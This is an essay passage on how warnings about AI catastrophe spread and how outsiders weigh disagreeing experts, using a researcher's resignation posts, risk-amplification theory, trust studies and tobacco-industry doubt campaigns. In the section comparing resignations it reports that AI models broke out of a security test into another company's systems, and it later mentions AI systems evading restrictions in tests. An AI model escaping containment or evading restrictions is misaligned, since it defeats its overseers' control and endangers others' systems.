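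People also do not always act on the risks they see. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation*, asked 491 people to consider using an AI system for health advice. Some first read material that emphasised its benefits, and others read about inaccurate answers and missed warning signs. The second group saw more risk, but on average their attitude to using the system and their intention to use it did not differ from the first group's. This is weak evidence about AI catastrophe, because reading one text about a health chatbot is very different from following months of news about extinction. But it is a reason not to assume that rising concern changes behaviour.

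Messages lose detail as people repeat them. In an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues, described in Kasperson and colleagues' 2022 review, information passed along chains of ten people became shorter and less accurate, and the versions in different chains grew apart. Jagiello and Hills (2018) note that the experiment used a controversial topic and that the retelling amplified the risk. Audiences do not simply absorb the messages that reach them. A study published by HSE (2001), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, found that the public are sophisticated users of the media. It concluded that the social amplification framework raises useful questions but cannot fully explain how varied media affect their audiences.

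### Coxon's resignation, step by step

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Coxon published seven posts on X. The announcement was itself the risk event, since there had been no explosion or leak. Coxon was also the first amplification station, and condensed three years of work at two companies into a few hundred words. The posts contain all four parts of a message. Coxon's resignation after three years of research is a fact. The claim that the companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence is partly an inference. "Neither company is acting responsibly", which *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes from the first post, is a value judgement. The symbol is "gambling with our lives", the phrase that newspapers put in their headlines.

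Colleagues then reinforced the warning. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two other safety researchers at the company, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed the account. The news media picked up the story next. *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, said 100 million people had seen the posts, and that number became a reason for further coverage.

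The message changed on its way to the public. Coxon had reported what people inside the companies think AI could do, but Marcus titled his rebuttal *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, which denies a much stronger claim. Qualifications like "they believe" and "could" are easily lost when someone shortens a message.

The information had all four attributes. Its volume was huge and its language was dramatic. The symbolism came from a young researcher giving up a job at a company about to become extremely valuable. Experts such as LeCun disputed the danger, but Anthropic's own staff, who would be expected to deny the account of the company, mostly confirmed it.

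The response mechanisms are harder to observe. The resignation closely matches the second row of the 1988 table, and people may well have taken it to mean that the companies were hiding something. Yet Hubinger was still employed at Anthropic and was openly giving a figure above 10 percent, which is hard to reconcile with concealment. People who already disliked the AI industry, for whatever reason, had a new argument against it. The same description could have been written if the posts had drawn only ten thousand views, so it does not explain why they spread. Explaining that requires comparing them with warnings that did not spread.

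### Why this resignation and not the others

Lichtenberg compares Coxon's departure with earlier ones. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

| Who | When | Reach on X | Public opposition to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | May 2023 | No comparable figure; spoke to the *New York Times* | Not yet a political issue |
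| Leike | May 2024 | 6.1 million views | Barely existed |
| Sharma | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours | Just becoming a majority |
| Coxon | September 2026 | Over 100 million within days | 71% or more against one nearby |

The size of the estimate cannot explain the difference. Lichtenberg reports that Hinton has put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, in the same range as Hubinger's estimate. Seniority cannot explain it either, since Coxon was 27 and far less well known than Hinton.

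The view counts are also hard to compare, because they cover different lengths of time. X also counts views rather than viewers, so one person can count several times. By 13 September, paddo put the total for Coxon's seven-post thread at 169 million, 28 times Leike's figure. Even if every reader had been counted once for each post, the thread would have had about 24 million readers, roughly four times Leike's total. Coxon therefore almost certainly reached more people than Leike, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

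Public endorsement by colleagues is one plausible explanation for the post's spread. Kasperson and colleagues note that people tend to believe a factual statement more when they hear it from several sources. A reader who might have dismissed Coxon as a disgruntled employee then saw the head of Anthropic's alignment science team agree. Stanciuc's article about Hubinger's reply appeared shortly after midnight in California, within hours of the first post, so the endorsement came early enough to have caused much of the spread. The attention probably prompted some of the later endorsements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", but he might have said nothing if few people had read the post.

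The main evidence against this explanation is an open letter of July 2026, which urged the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. More than 1,100 people who worked at leading AI companies signed it, among them OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. The letter had far more endorsement than Coxon did, from more senior people, yet by Lichtenberg's account it produced no comparable political response. Endorsement was therefore not enough by itself. It may still have helped, because the two cases also differed in other ways. The letter made a fairly technical request on behalf of many people, whereas Coxon was one person giving up a job over a danger to everyone's life.

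Lichtenberg also suggests that anger about data centers had prepared the audience. When Hinton left Google, ChatGPT was about five months old and few people objected to data centers. By September 2026, a Reuters/Ipsos survey found that 64 percent of respondents did not think building data centers rapidly was a good thing. Gallup and the Economist/YouGov found that at least 71 percent opposed one in their own area, which is more opposition than nuclear plants face. The framework's group mechanism would predict that people who already distrust an industry are quicker to share a warning about it.

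But the order of the cases doesn't fit this explanation well. Opposition was much stronger when Sharma resigned than when Leike did, yet Sharma's post reached fewer people. This may be because opinion was only just turning in February, or because Leike was better known. The July letter also appeared when opposition was already high. And worrying about electricity bills, as 77 percent of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents did, doesn't obviously make someone more inclined to worry about extinction.

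The third explanation is an availability cascade, an idea from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible when it comes to mind easily, so as some people repeat it, others hear it more often and become more likely to believe and repeat it themselves. Lichtenberg stresses that a cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one. The number of people who saw Coxon's posts is therefore no evidence that Coxon was more likely to be right than Sharma.

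A closely related process, the information cascade, can occur even when everyone reasons well. Suppose people decide one after another whether a technology is dangerous. Each has a private impression that is right two times out of three, and can see what earlier people decided but not why. If the first two both say "dangerous", a third whose own impression is "safe" has two impressions of danger against one of safety, and reasonably joins the majority. Everyone after that does the same, for the same reason. A thousand people may then agree based on only two impressions, and if the technology is safe, there is one chance in nine that both of those impressions were wrong.

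A cascade would explain why nearly identical warnings had such different fates, since small chance differences in early visibility can decide whether one starts, but it would have explained the opposite result equally well, if Sharma's post had spread widely and Coxon's had not. Testing the idea would require releasing the same message several times to separate audiences and measuring how much the results varied, which nobody could do in September 2026. Another possible explanation is that repeated exposure over the years made extinction seem more plausible to everyone, but then Sharma should have done better than Leike.

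AI had also changed between the resignations. Lichtenberg gives this less weight than the other differences, but by September OpenAI's models had broken out of a security test and into another company's systems. Readers who had followed that story had better reason to take Coxon seriously than readers in 2023 had to take Hinton seriously. If this explanation is right, the audience was partly responding to evidence, and repetition and resentment explain less of its response.

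Four resignations are too few to separate these causes. Coxon's case differed from the others in the endorsements, the public mood, the state of AI, the wording of the posts, and perhaps how X chose what to show people. The comparison also started from a viral post and looked back for similar ones, so it leaves out resignations that hardly anyone noticed. Some of those may have had every feature thought to explain Coxon's success. The cases do show that neither fame nor a mass endorsement guarantees this kind of response.

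### Politicians as an audience

Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support one bill. It also describes the push for a federal law as reignited, which suggests the push had begun earlier. Coxon may therefore have affected when the senators acted more than whether they wanted to.

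The 2026 polls on data centers should not be counted among these effects. Opposition became a majority in February and March, and the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania moved to pause or restrict construction over the summer, all before Coxon posted anything. Local opponents had already blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter. This opposition came from other worries about AI. A person's view of data centers also doesn't show whether they believe AI might kill everyone. To show that the resignation changed opinion about catastrophe, pollsters would need to have asked the same question about catastrophe before and after it, as Frewer and colleagues did with genetically modified food.

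Cruz spoke before pollsters could have reported much about the public's reaction. Politicians often respond to the concern they expect. When Britain adopted a precautionary approach to mobile phones, the public health minister, Tessa Jowell, described setting up an expert inquiry as a way to "keep ahead of public anxiety". Adam Burgess argues that ministers acted on their own initiative because the earlier scandal over BSE (mad cow disease) had shaken their confidence, and that they treated media interest as a substitute for public concern. Wardman and Lofstedt, in *Anticipating or Accommodating to Public Concern?*, think this gives citizens too little credit. They consider the precaution itself a ripple effect, and trace part of the pressure for it to residents who protested against a local phone mast and, together with politicians and the media, made it a national issue.

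The disagreement matters for legitimacy. If citizens raised the alarm through protests and letters, a government can defend its precaution as a response to the people it represents. That defence is weaker if ministers were reacting to headlines, even if the precaution was sensible. A hundred million views show only that many people, in many countries, looked at something, though they can be mistaken for a popular demand for action.

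### Amplified compared with what?

Calling a response amplified seems to imply that it had a right size. Steve Rayner and Arie Rip both raised this objection in 1988, soon after the framework appeared. The James Hutton Institute's *It was like the Titanic* illustrates it with researchers who count mentions of the Zika virus on Twitter. Their count may be accurate, but the framework provides no way to determine how many mentions are too many. The label "amplified" can then be used to dismiss people who worry about a risk, while campaigners who want more action can always say that their risk has been overlooked.

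Kasperson and colleagues denied from the start that there is a "true" risk which society distorts. They also accepted that amplification can correct a technical assessment, because a calculation of deaths and injuries leaves out things people reasonably care about, such as fairness or the loss of confidence in institutions. This position is better than critics sometimes allow, but Kasperson and colleagues do not hold to it consistently. In their 1988 article, they describe radon as a case of "underestimation and underresponse", which presupposes some standard for what the response should have been.

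People usually judge whether a warning has been amplified or weakened by comparing it with expert opinion. This works tolerably well for radon, where experts broadly agree, but it fails for AI. Experts' estimates of the danger from AI are far apart, so studying how Coxon's posts spread can't settle whether they amplified it. If the highest estimates are right, legislators had been ignoring an enormous danger for years, and the posts began to correct an extreme case of attenuation. If LeCun is right, the posts are an extreme case of amplification.

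*Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* (Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues, 2018) points out that experts can read the same evidence differently, as they have with the weedkiller glyphosate, and can also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Anyone who judges the public response to a warning against one expert's opinion is therefore taking a side on both questions.

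Busby and Duckett (2012), in *Social risk amplification as an attribution*, propose dropping the standard. They treat amplification as something people accuse each other of when they respond differently to a risk, which can be studied without knowing who is right. Busby and Onggo describe interviews and focus groups with about 70 people, including farmers, vets, virologists, journalists and mothers of young children, about diseases that spread from animals to humans. The researchers had expected laypeople to correct their first impressions after hearing from experts, but found no evidence that they did. People on all sides kept their own view and looked for reasons why the others were exaggerating or playing down the danger. After an outbreak of bird flu in 2007, for example, one group attributed the official advice that the risk was very small to a conspiracy between industry and government.

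Adjusting for each other's supposed distortions could drive people apart. Suppose one expert thinks a risk is 20 percent and another thinks it is 1 percent, and each decides that the other is out by a factor of twenty. The second expert then finds new evidence and doubles the estimate to 2 percent. The first multiplies this by twenty and hears 40 percent. If the first expert comes down to 10 percent instead, the second divides by twenty and hears half a percent. In both cases, one expert moves towards the other, but the other takes the move as support for a more extreme estimate. Busby and Onggo examined this more carefully with a computer model in which a risk manager and the public repeatedly make such adjustments. The basic processes of the 1988 framework already produced polarised responses, and adding the adjustments made the polarisation considerably worse. In more complex versions,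 anxiety stayed high after the simulated outbreak had ended.

A simulation shows what follows from its assumptions, and real experts can talk to each other and explain their reasons. Even so, the result suggests that better communication may not settle the argument over AI. When LeCun says that people in AI safety have an agenda, and people in AI safety say that the companies have a financial interest in sounding calm, each side gives outsiders a reason to discount whatever the other says next. Some of these accusations will be accurate, so outsiders cannot ignore them and need a way to judge the accusations that does not depend on which estimate they already prefer.

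Critics also complain that the framework cannot predict anything. Cantor and colleagues found it useful for organising the history of the opioid crisis but not for working out when a response was inappropriate. Kasperson and colleagues reply in the 2022 review that it was always a framework rather than a theory, and that it can guide research and public communication without making predictions. The original article said that any predictive power would have to be tested over time. The reply is fair for historians, who can use a good list of things to look for. But the framework is less useful to a researcher who is considering resigning and wants to know beforehand whether anyone will listen.

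Being unable to predict which warnings will spread would matter less if experts agreed, because an agency can keep acting on an agreed danger such as radon whether or not anyone is talking about it. When experts disagree, politicians are more likely to treat public attention as a sign of which ones to heed. But if the spread of warnings is unpredictable, a legislator has little reason to think that the ones that spread are the best supported. Likewise, a member of Congress who heard nothing about Sharma in February could not infer that Anthropic's researchers were calm.

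## How outsiders decide which experts to believe

Since the reach of a warning is a poor guide to whether it is true, a legislator has to judge the experts themselves. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, set out the simplest version of the problem. Two experts contradict each other, and a novice has to decide which one to believe without first becoming an expert. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses describe a crime differently. The juror saw nothing, but can find out whether each witness was really there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman looks for similar checks on people whose expertise is intellectual, and lists five kinds of evidence a novice might have:

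- the arguments the two experts give;
- whether other experts agree with them;
- what other experts think of their competence, including their credentials;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

Goldman also distinguishes two senses of "expert". In the strong sense, experts have many more true beliefs about their subject than most people do, and the skill to answer new questions about it. In the weak sense, they only need to know the existing evidence and what prominent people in the field think of it. LeCun and Hinton are both experts on AI catastrophe in the weak sense. If one of them is badly wrong about the danger, he is not an expert on it in the strong sense, but nobody can yet show which of them is wrong.

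### Goldman's tests applied to AI catastrophe

A novice can't check many of the technical statements in an expert's argument, but can still watch how the experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more, even if the novice can't tell whether the answers are right. Goldman admits that this is weak evidence, because a practised debater can seem well informed. *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, by Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, responds to opponents' objections at length. It shows readers that Bengio has replies, but Bengio chose which objections to answer. The adversarial collaboration of 2023 was a fairer contest because each side had weeks to respond, but neither changed its views much, which looks like a draw to a spectator.

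Credentials do not settle the disagreement either, since there are Turing Award winners on both sides. Goldman treats a credential as a statement by established experts that someone has mastered the methods and basic facts of a field. The Turing Award recognised work on how to build AI systems, which is different from knowing whether people will keep control of them. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* challenges expertise more broadly, citing evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices'. This is hard to believe of all experts, because astronomers can predict eclipses and novices can't. But estimating the chance of extinction is much more like the judgements Mizrahi has in mind than like predicting an eclipse.

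An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap might arise because companies pay for studies of their more promising drugs, but a novice who knew nothing else would be right to trust the nonprofit studies more.

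It is harder to say which way interests point on AI. A company gains if people think its product is safe, but it may also gain if they think the product is extraordinarily powerful. Safety researchers need funders to take the danger seriously, and Goldman warns that a whole research community can get into the habit of exaggerating its evidence to attract money. Coxon looks better on this test than most, because resigning was costly. That is good evidence of sincerity, but a sincere person can still be wrong. (Interested parties can also set out to mislead outsiders, which makes the test harder to apply.)

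Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence for deciding which experts to believe. In 2001, only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, and a novice can establish this without learning any astronomy. That expert can then vouch for colleagues and students.

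Nobody can build a track record of predicting extinction, but smaller predictions help a little. People who expected rapid AI progress have had to revise their views less since 2025 than people who didn't. This is a reason to listen to them about what AI will be able to do next, but a weaker reason to believe them about whether anyone will be able to control it. To judge their views on control, an outsider would want a record of predictions about it, such as how often AI systems will evade their restrictions in tests and whether the usual countermeasures will stop them.

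### Why ten experts can count as one

The remaining test is agreement, and how much it should count depends on how the experts came to agree. Suppose an outsider starts by giving a technology a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. Each expert has a 60 percent chance of calling it dangerous if it is, and a 40 percent chance of calling it dangerous if it is safe. One expert who says "dangerous" therefore multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, which raises the chance of danger to about 14 percent. Ten experts who reached that view separately multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, or about 58 in total, which raises the chance to about 86 percent. If nine of the ten are repeating what the first one said, the odds rise by 1.5 only once, and the chance stays at about 14 percent.

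| Who says "dangerous" | Odds multiplied by | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 1 | 10% |
| One expert | 1.5 | 14% |
| Ten experts, nine of them copying the first | 1.5 | 14% |
| Ten experts, three independent and seven copying | 3.4 | 27% |
| Ten independent experts | 58 | 86% |

Counting experts can even lead outsiders to the less likely conclusion. If ten experts who all follow one leader say "dangerous" and three independent experts say "safe", the probability of danger falls to about 5 percent.

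Goldman proves the general result. Once the first expert has said "dangerous", agreement from a second multiplies the odds by a further factor:

P(second agrees, if the technology is dangerous) ÷ P(second agrees, if it is safe)

Both probabilities assume that the first expert has already said "dangerous". A devoted follower agrees whether or not the first expert is right, so the factor is 1 ÷ 1 and the second opinion adds nothing. The same is true of someone who goes along with the first expert 80 percent of the time, right or wrong, because 0.8 ÷ 0.8 is also 1. The second opinion counts only if the second expert would have been less likely to agree had the first been wrong. That can happen if the second expert has separate evidence, or examined the first expert's reasons and was prepared to reject them.

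Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind this argument is not true in general, and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. To see how the principle might mislead, suppose ten people each look hard for the most reliable scientist on some question and all choose the same one. None of them has studied the question, but their choice is still evidence about the scientist, and an outsider who gave followers no weight would miss it. Goldman's formula can allow for this, because such careful followers would be less likely to choose a leader who was wrong.

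AI experts' judgments are only partly independent. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned participants came from overlapping circles and most of the sceptics were superforecasters, so the members of each group probably shared some habits of reasoning. Hubinger's endorsement of Coxon's account added a good deal to the evidence about what people at Anthropic believe, but less to the evidence that AI will kill anyone, because two people at the same company are likely to have heard many of the same arguments.

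Goldman concludes that outsiders can reasonably side with the majority when nearly all the experts agree, but that when experts are more evenly divided, the smaller group may deserve more weight. Experts are divided on AI catastrophe, and surveys rarely ask respondents where their opinions came from. A legislator could ask witnesses what led them to their estimates, apart from their colleagues' opinions.

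A more basic difficulty with all five tests is that using them well takes some expertise. A novice has to tell a real rebuttal from an evasion, and a relevant prediction from an irrelevant one. Goldman doesn't claim to have solved this, and calls the result "decidedly mixed".

### What people go by

Psychological research suggests that people use some of Goldman's tests and at least one other. Eiser and White (2005), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, draw on more than 50 years of studies and report that we trust people more when we see them as knowledgeable, honest and similar to ourselves. Similarity may be a sensible thing to look for in someone who will make decisions for us, but it is not a reason to think they know more about chemistry or computers.

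People's values can affect whom they regard as an expert. The Journalist's Resource's *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus* summarises a 2011 study by Dan Kahan and colleagues, who surveyed 1,500 US adults. In one part, participants read about invented scientists with excellent credentials. Some saw a scientist argue that a risk was high, and others saw the same scientist argue that it was low. When the scientist called climate change an established danger, people with egalitarian values were over 70 percentage points more likely than people with individualistic values to consider him an expert. When he called the evidence unsettled, the individualists were over 50 points more likely to do so.

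This result weakens the hope that people will simply follow the majority of experts. Someone can count the experts honestly and still get a biased total if they first excluded those who seemed unqualified because they disagreed. How the result applies to AI is less clear. In September 2026, Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders both took the danger seriously, so political values did not predict opinion as well as they do on climate change. That could change if one party adopts the issue.

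*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* reports an experiment with 10,527 people that tested the effects of learning how far scientists agree. Reading about the consensus moved people's estimates of how many scientists agree 0.47 standard deviations towards the true figure, a moderate effect. It moved their own beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations and did not directly increase support for public action. A second message, which added that scientists agree climate change is a crisis, worked no better.

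The messages had more effect on right-leaning people and on those with less trust in climate scientists, perhaps because more of them had underestimated how much scientists agree. So cultural values do not prevent people from responding to the information. But people can evidently learn what scientists think without wanting the government to act on it.

People may also judge scientists by whether they agree with each other. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024) proposes, based on a survey experiment with 2,545 people, that a consensus message changes opinions of climate scientists as well as beliefs about the climate. If so, open disagreement could make AI researchers look less competent, even when they disagree because the question is hard. They may already have less public goodwill than climate scientists, judging by a ScienceBlog report headed *Americans trust AI scientists less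 than climate experts*.

### Whether honesty about uncertainty costs trust

Experts sometimes hide their uncertainty because they fear that outsiders will stop listening. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether disclosing uncertainty lowers trust, using four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. People read short news-style texts on subjects such as climate change and immigration. Some gave a single number, some added a numerical range, and some described the uncertainty in words. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but a range lowered their trust only slightly, and verbal statements lowered it somewhat more. Readers' existing beliefs affected how far they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

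The result held up in a larger experiment on COVID-19 statistics, with 10,519 participants. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found that giving a range may slightly lower trust in the number but has no effect on trust in its source.

People can react in opposite ways even when the average effect is near zero. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies in which people read range estimates of environmental health risks. Between 25 and 49 percent took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 percent took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. So an expert who gives a range should expect to lose the trust of some listeners, though apparently not many.

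Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework: A Normative Perspective on Trust?*, note that there is little evidence that disclosing scientific uncertainty increases trust in experts. The experiments also used fairly ordinary statistics, with ranges that readers could grasp at a glance. Estimates of extinction risk are far more spread out. Even among the middle half of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, the highest estimate was 48 times the lowest. A reader might reasonably conclude from such a wide range that nobody knows the risk, rather than that the experts are honest.

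### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

Experts worry so much about candour partly because they believe lost trust is very hard to recover. Paul Slovic gave this idea its standard form in 1993. He asked 103 college students how much each of 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust in its management. Bad news had a much larger effect than good news. The only good news that raised trust much was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists would have legal authority to shut the plant down. The students evidently put more weight on someone else's power to stop the managers than on the managers' good record.

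Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same asymmetry when they questioned 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. But how people respond to news also depends on whom they already trust. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, which found evidence that existing trust can persist despite new information. People may explain away an agency's successes or failures when these don't fit their existing opinion of it.

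Bearth and Siegrist argue that trust has not declined steadily over the years, as one would expect if every loss of trust were large and every gain small. They cite a 2017 survey in which trust in national governments had risen or held steady in most European countries, and a 2018 US report that found stable confidence in the scientific community. A Pew Research Center study found that trust in American political institutions had fallen, though less than people supposed, but it did not find a fall in trust in scientists.

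This evidence is compatible with Slovic's experiment, which measured reactions to single events. Good news may have a small effect each time but arrive more often, or people may forget. But the evidence undermines the idea that trust is a limited stock that every mistake uses up. Bearth and Siegrist think this idea is itself harmful, because officials who expect to lose trust become defensive. They suggest that German politicians turned against nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident partly because they feared losing the public's trust just before elections. An AI scientist who conceals a doubt to protect the field's reputation would make a similar mistake, and would also create the kind of news that did the most damage in Slovic's study.

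### How people respond to warnings about AI

Researchers have now studied consensus messages about AI, but not yet about the part of AI that matters most here. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (February 2026) reports two preregistered experiments, in which the researchers fixed their plans before collecting the data. Messages about scientific agreement indirectly increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness of it. People who read them thought more scientists agreed, which gave them more favourable beliefs and more hope, and those increased their support. The messages worked more through beliefs among people who doubted that scientists work together effectively, and more through hope among people with more confidence in scientists' teamwork.

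The agreement in these messages was about the benefits of AI. An equivalent message about catastrophe would be dishonest, because experts do not agree how likely it is. The closest thing is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published in May 2023. It called for making the reduction of human extinction risk from AI "a global priority", and named pandemics and nuclear war as comparable dangers. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but signing did not require them to agree on how likely extinction is.

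The research group Rethink Priorities found that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the CAIS statement on AI and 26 percent disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (Moss and Sleegers, 2023) describes a second survey of 1,101 US adults, in which the 342 who disagreed explained why in writing. The most common objection, in 36 percent of the explanations, was that other problems, often climate change, matter more. Twenty-three percent denied that AI would cause extinction, and 22 percent thought it was not a threat yet. About 9 percent thought people would stay in control of AI, and about 9 percent mentioned its benefits. Only 3 percent dismissed the danger as science fiction.

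All of these objections are about AI or about priorities. Distrust of the people who signed the statement is not among the main themes, although the respondents were reacting to a sentence and may not have known who had signed it. Rethink Priorities also acknowledges that they may have given respectable reasons for a reaction they had already had. But if their explanations are roughly accurate, many people who reject a warning are comparing the claim with what they already know, without weighing up the experts at all. One respondent doubted the danger because Siri could not reliably take down a text message. That was a fair observation about Siri in 2023, but AI has since improved enough to give anyone who reasoned that way cause to reconsider.

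The comparison with nuclear war and pandemics probably reduced support for the statement. Many respondents objected specifically to putting AI on the same level, and some of them still wanted it monitored or controlled. Treating the 26 percent as people who see no danger would therefore overstate the opposition to precautions.

A newer study shows that a good speaker can shift an audience's views in an hour. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked 89 attendees before and after the event for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad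 if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
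| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the comparison leaves out about half of the roughly 180 people in the room. There was no control group, and some attendees may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. The result in the expert row depends on two people who changed their minds. So the study can't show how the public would respond.

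The newcomers changed their views the most, and their confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares think they were updating their beliefs in response to new arguments. That may be right, since newcomers had the most to learn, but they were also the least able to notice a weak argument. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, who had weeks to study the question, barely changed their views. They were a very different group, chosen for their scepticism, but the contrast is a reason to be careful with opinions formed in an evening.

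### Cues that track expertise and cues that only persuade

Outsiders can sort these cues by whether each would look different if the expert were wrong. A record of correct predictions would, because someone who misunderstands AI will sooner or later get an easily checked question wrong. Agreement among people who worked separately would too. An expert's handling of objections is less reliable, but questioning does expose some mistaken positions, particularly when an informed opponent chooses the questions. Credentials help to exclude people who don't know the field but are little help in choosing between two people who do.

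A conflict of interest is a reason to give less weight to what someone says, but it doesn't justify believing the opposite. If a company's scientist calls AI safe, an outsider should mostly ignore the statement and look for someone with less to gain.

An expert's similarity to the listener is no evidence that the expert is right, since a mistaken expert can share the listener's values as easily as a correct one. Neither is a long list of signatures when nobody knows how the signers formed their views. Fluency and confidence are not much better. A personal sacrifice like Coxon's shows that the person sincerely believes the warning, but they could still be wrong. Numerical ranges barely affect trust in either direction, and a wide range can come from someone careful or someone who has no idea. Ranges are still worth asking for because they make it easier to hold experts to what they said.

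Outsiders trying to judge expert claims about AI catastrophe have plenty of persuasive cues but few informative ones. A legislator who applied Goldman's tests carefully could dismiss some witnesses as uninformed or compromised, but would probably still face well-qualified people on both sides. It would then be reasonable to stop trying to decide which side is right and to treat both estimates as plausible. The legislator could also ask each side to name something it expects to happen within a year that the other side does not. Checking those predictions would start to build the track record that outsiders currently lack, though it would not settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

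## Vested interests and manufactured doubt

A legislator who finds qualified people on both sides of a warning should also ask whether somebody paid for the disagreement. Manufactured doubt is doubt that an interested party promotes about a finding to delay action. The tobacco industry's campaign is unusually well documented because whistleblowers and lawsuits eventually exposed its private records.

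### How companies produced doubt

In 1950 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published research that confirmed an association between smoking and lung cancer. The heads of the biggest US tobacco companies turned to John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, and he convinced them that it was better to support science than to shun it. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that in 1954 they founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which funded studies and gave more prominence to scientists who doubted the link. Hill's firm also published a newsletter with items like "Lung Cancer Found in Non-Smoking Nuns", a headline quoted in *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*. The story may well have been true, but it was no evidence against the link, because nobody had claimed that smoking was the only cause of lung cancer. A worried smoker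 could easily have mistaken it for such evidence.

In a 1969 memo quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, someone at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product." The writer wanted to establish a controversy in the public's mind. In 1972 Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the industry's Tobacco Institute, told its president that the industry had followed one "holding strategy" for nearly twenty years. In the passage that SourceWatch reproduces, Panzer described "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" and encouraging objective research as the only way to resolve the question. Encouraging research worked so well as a delaying tactic because it sounds like good scientific practice. Research never reaches complete certainty, so a company that insists on it can always ask for another study.

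S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run the company's campaign and later broke with it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes him as saying that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" seems too strong, because drug regulators demand proof that a medicine is safe before anyone can sell it, and that demand delays the product rather than the precaution.

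Companies can also get the results they want without faking data. *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (Biddle and Leuschner, 2015) describes research on low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Ninety percent of the government-funded studies found an association with harm, but none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry's researchers had used a strain of rat unusually insensitive to oestrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A resembles. *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (Miller) describes an industry researcher who fed ladybirds genetically modified corn and found nearly all of them dead after eight days. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the corn was safe.

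The climate dispute involved more public methods. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer argued that the science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". According to Biddle and Leuschner, in 2007 the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes much regulation, offered scientists $10,000 for work that contradicted the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

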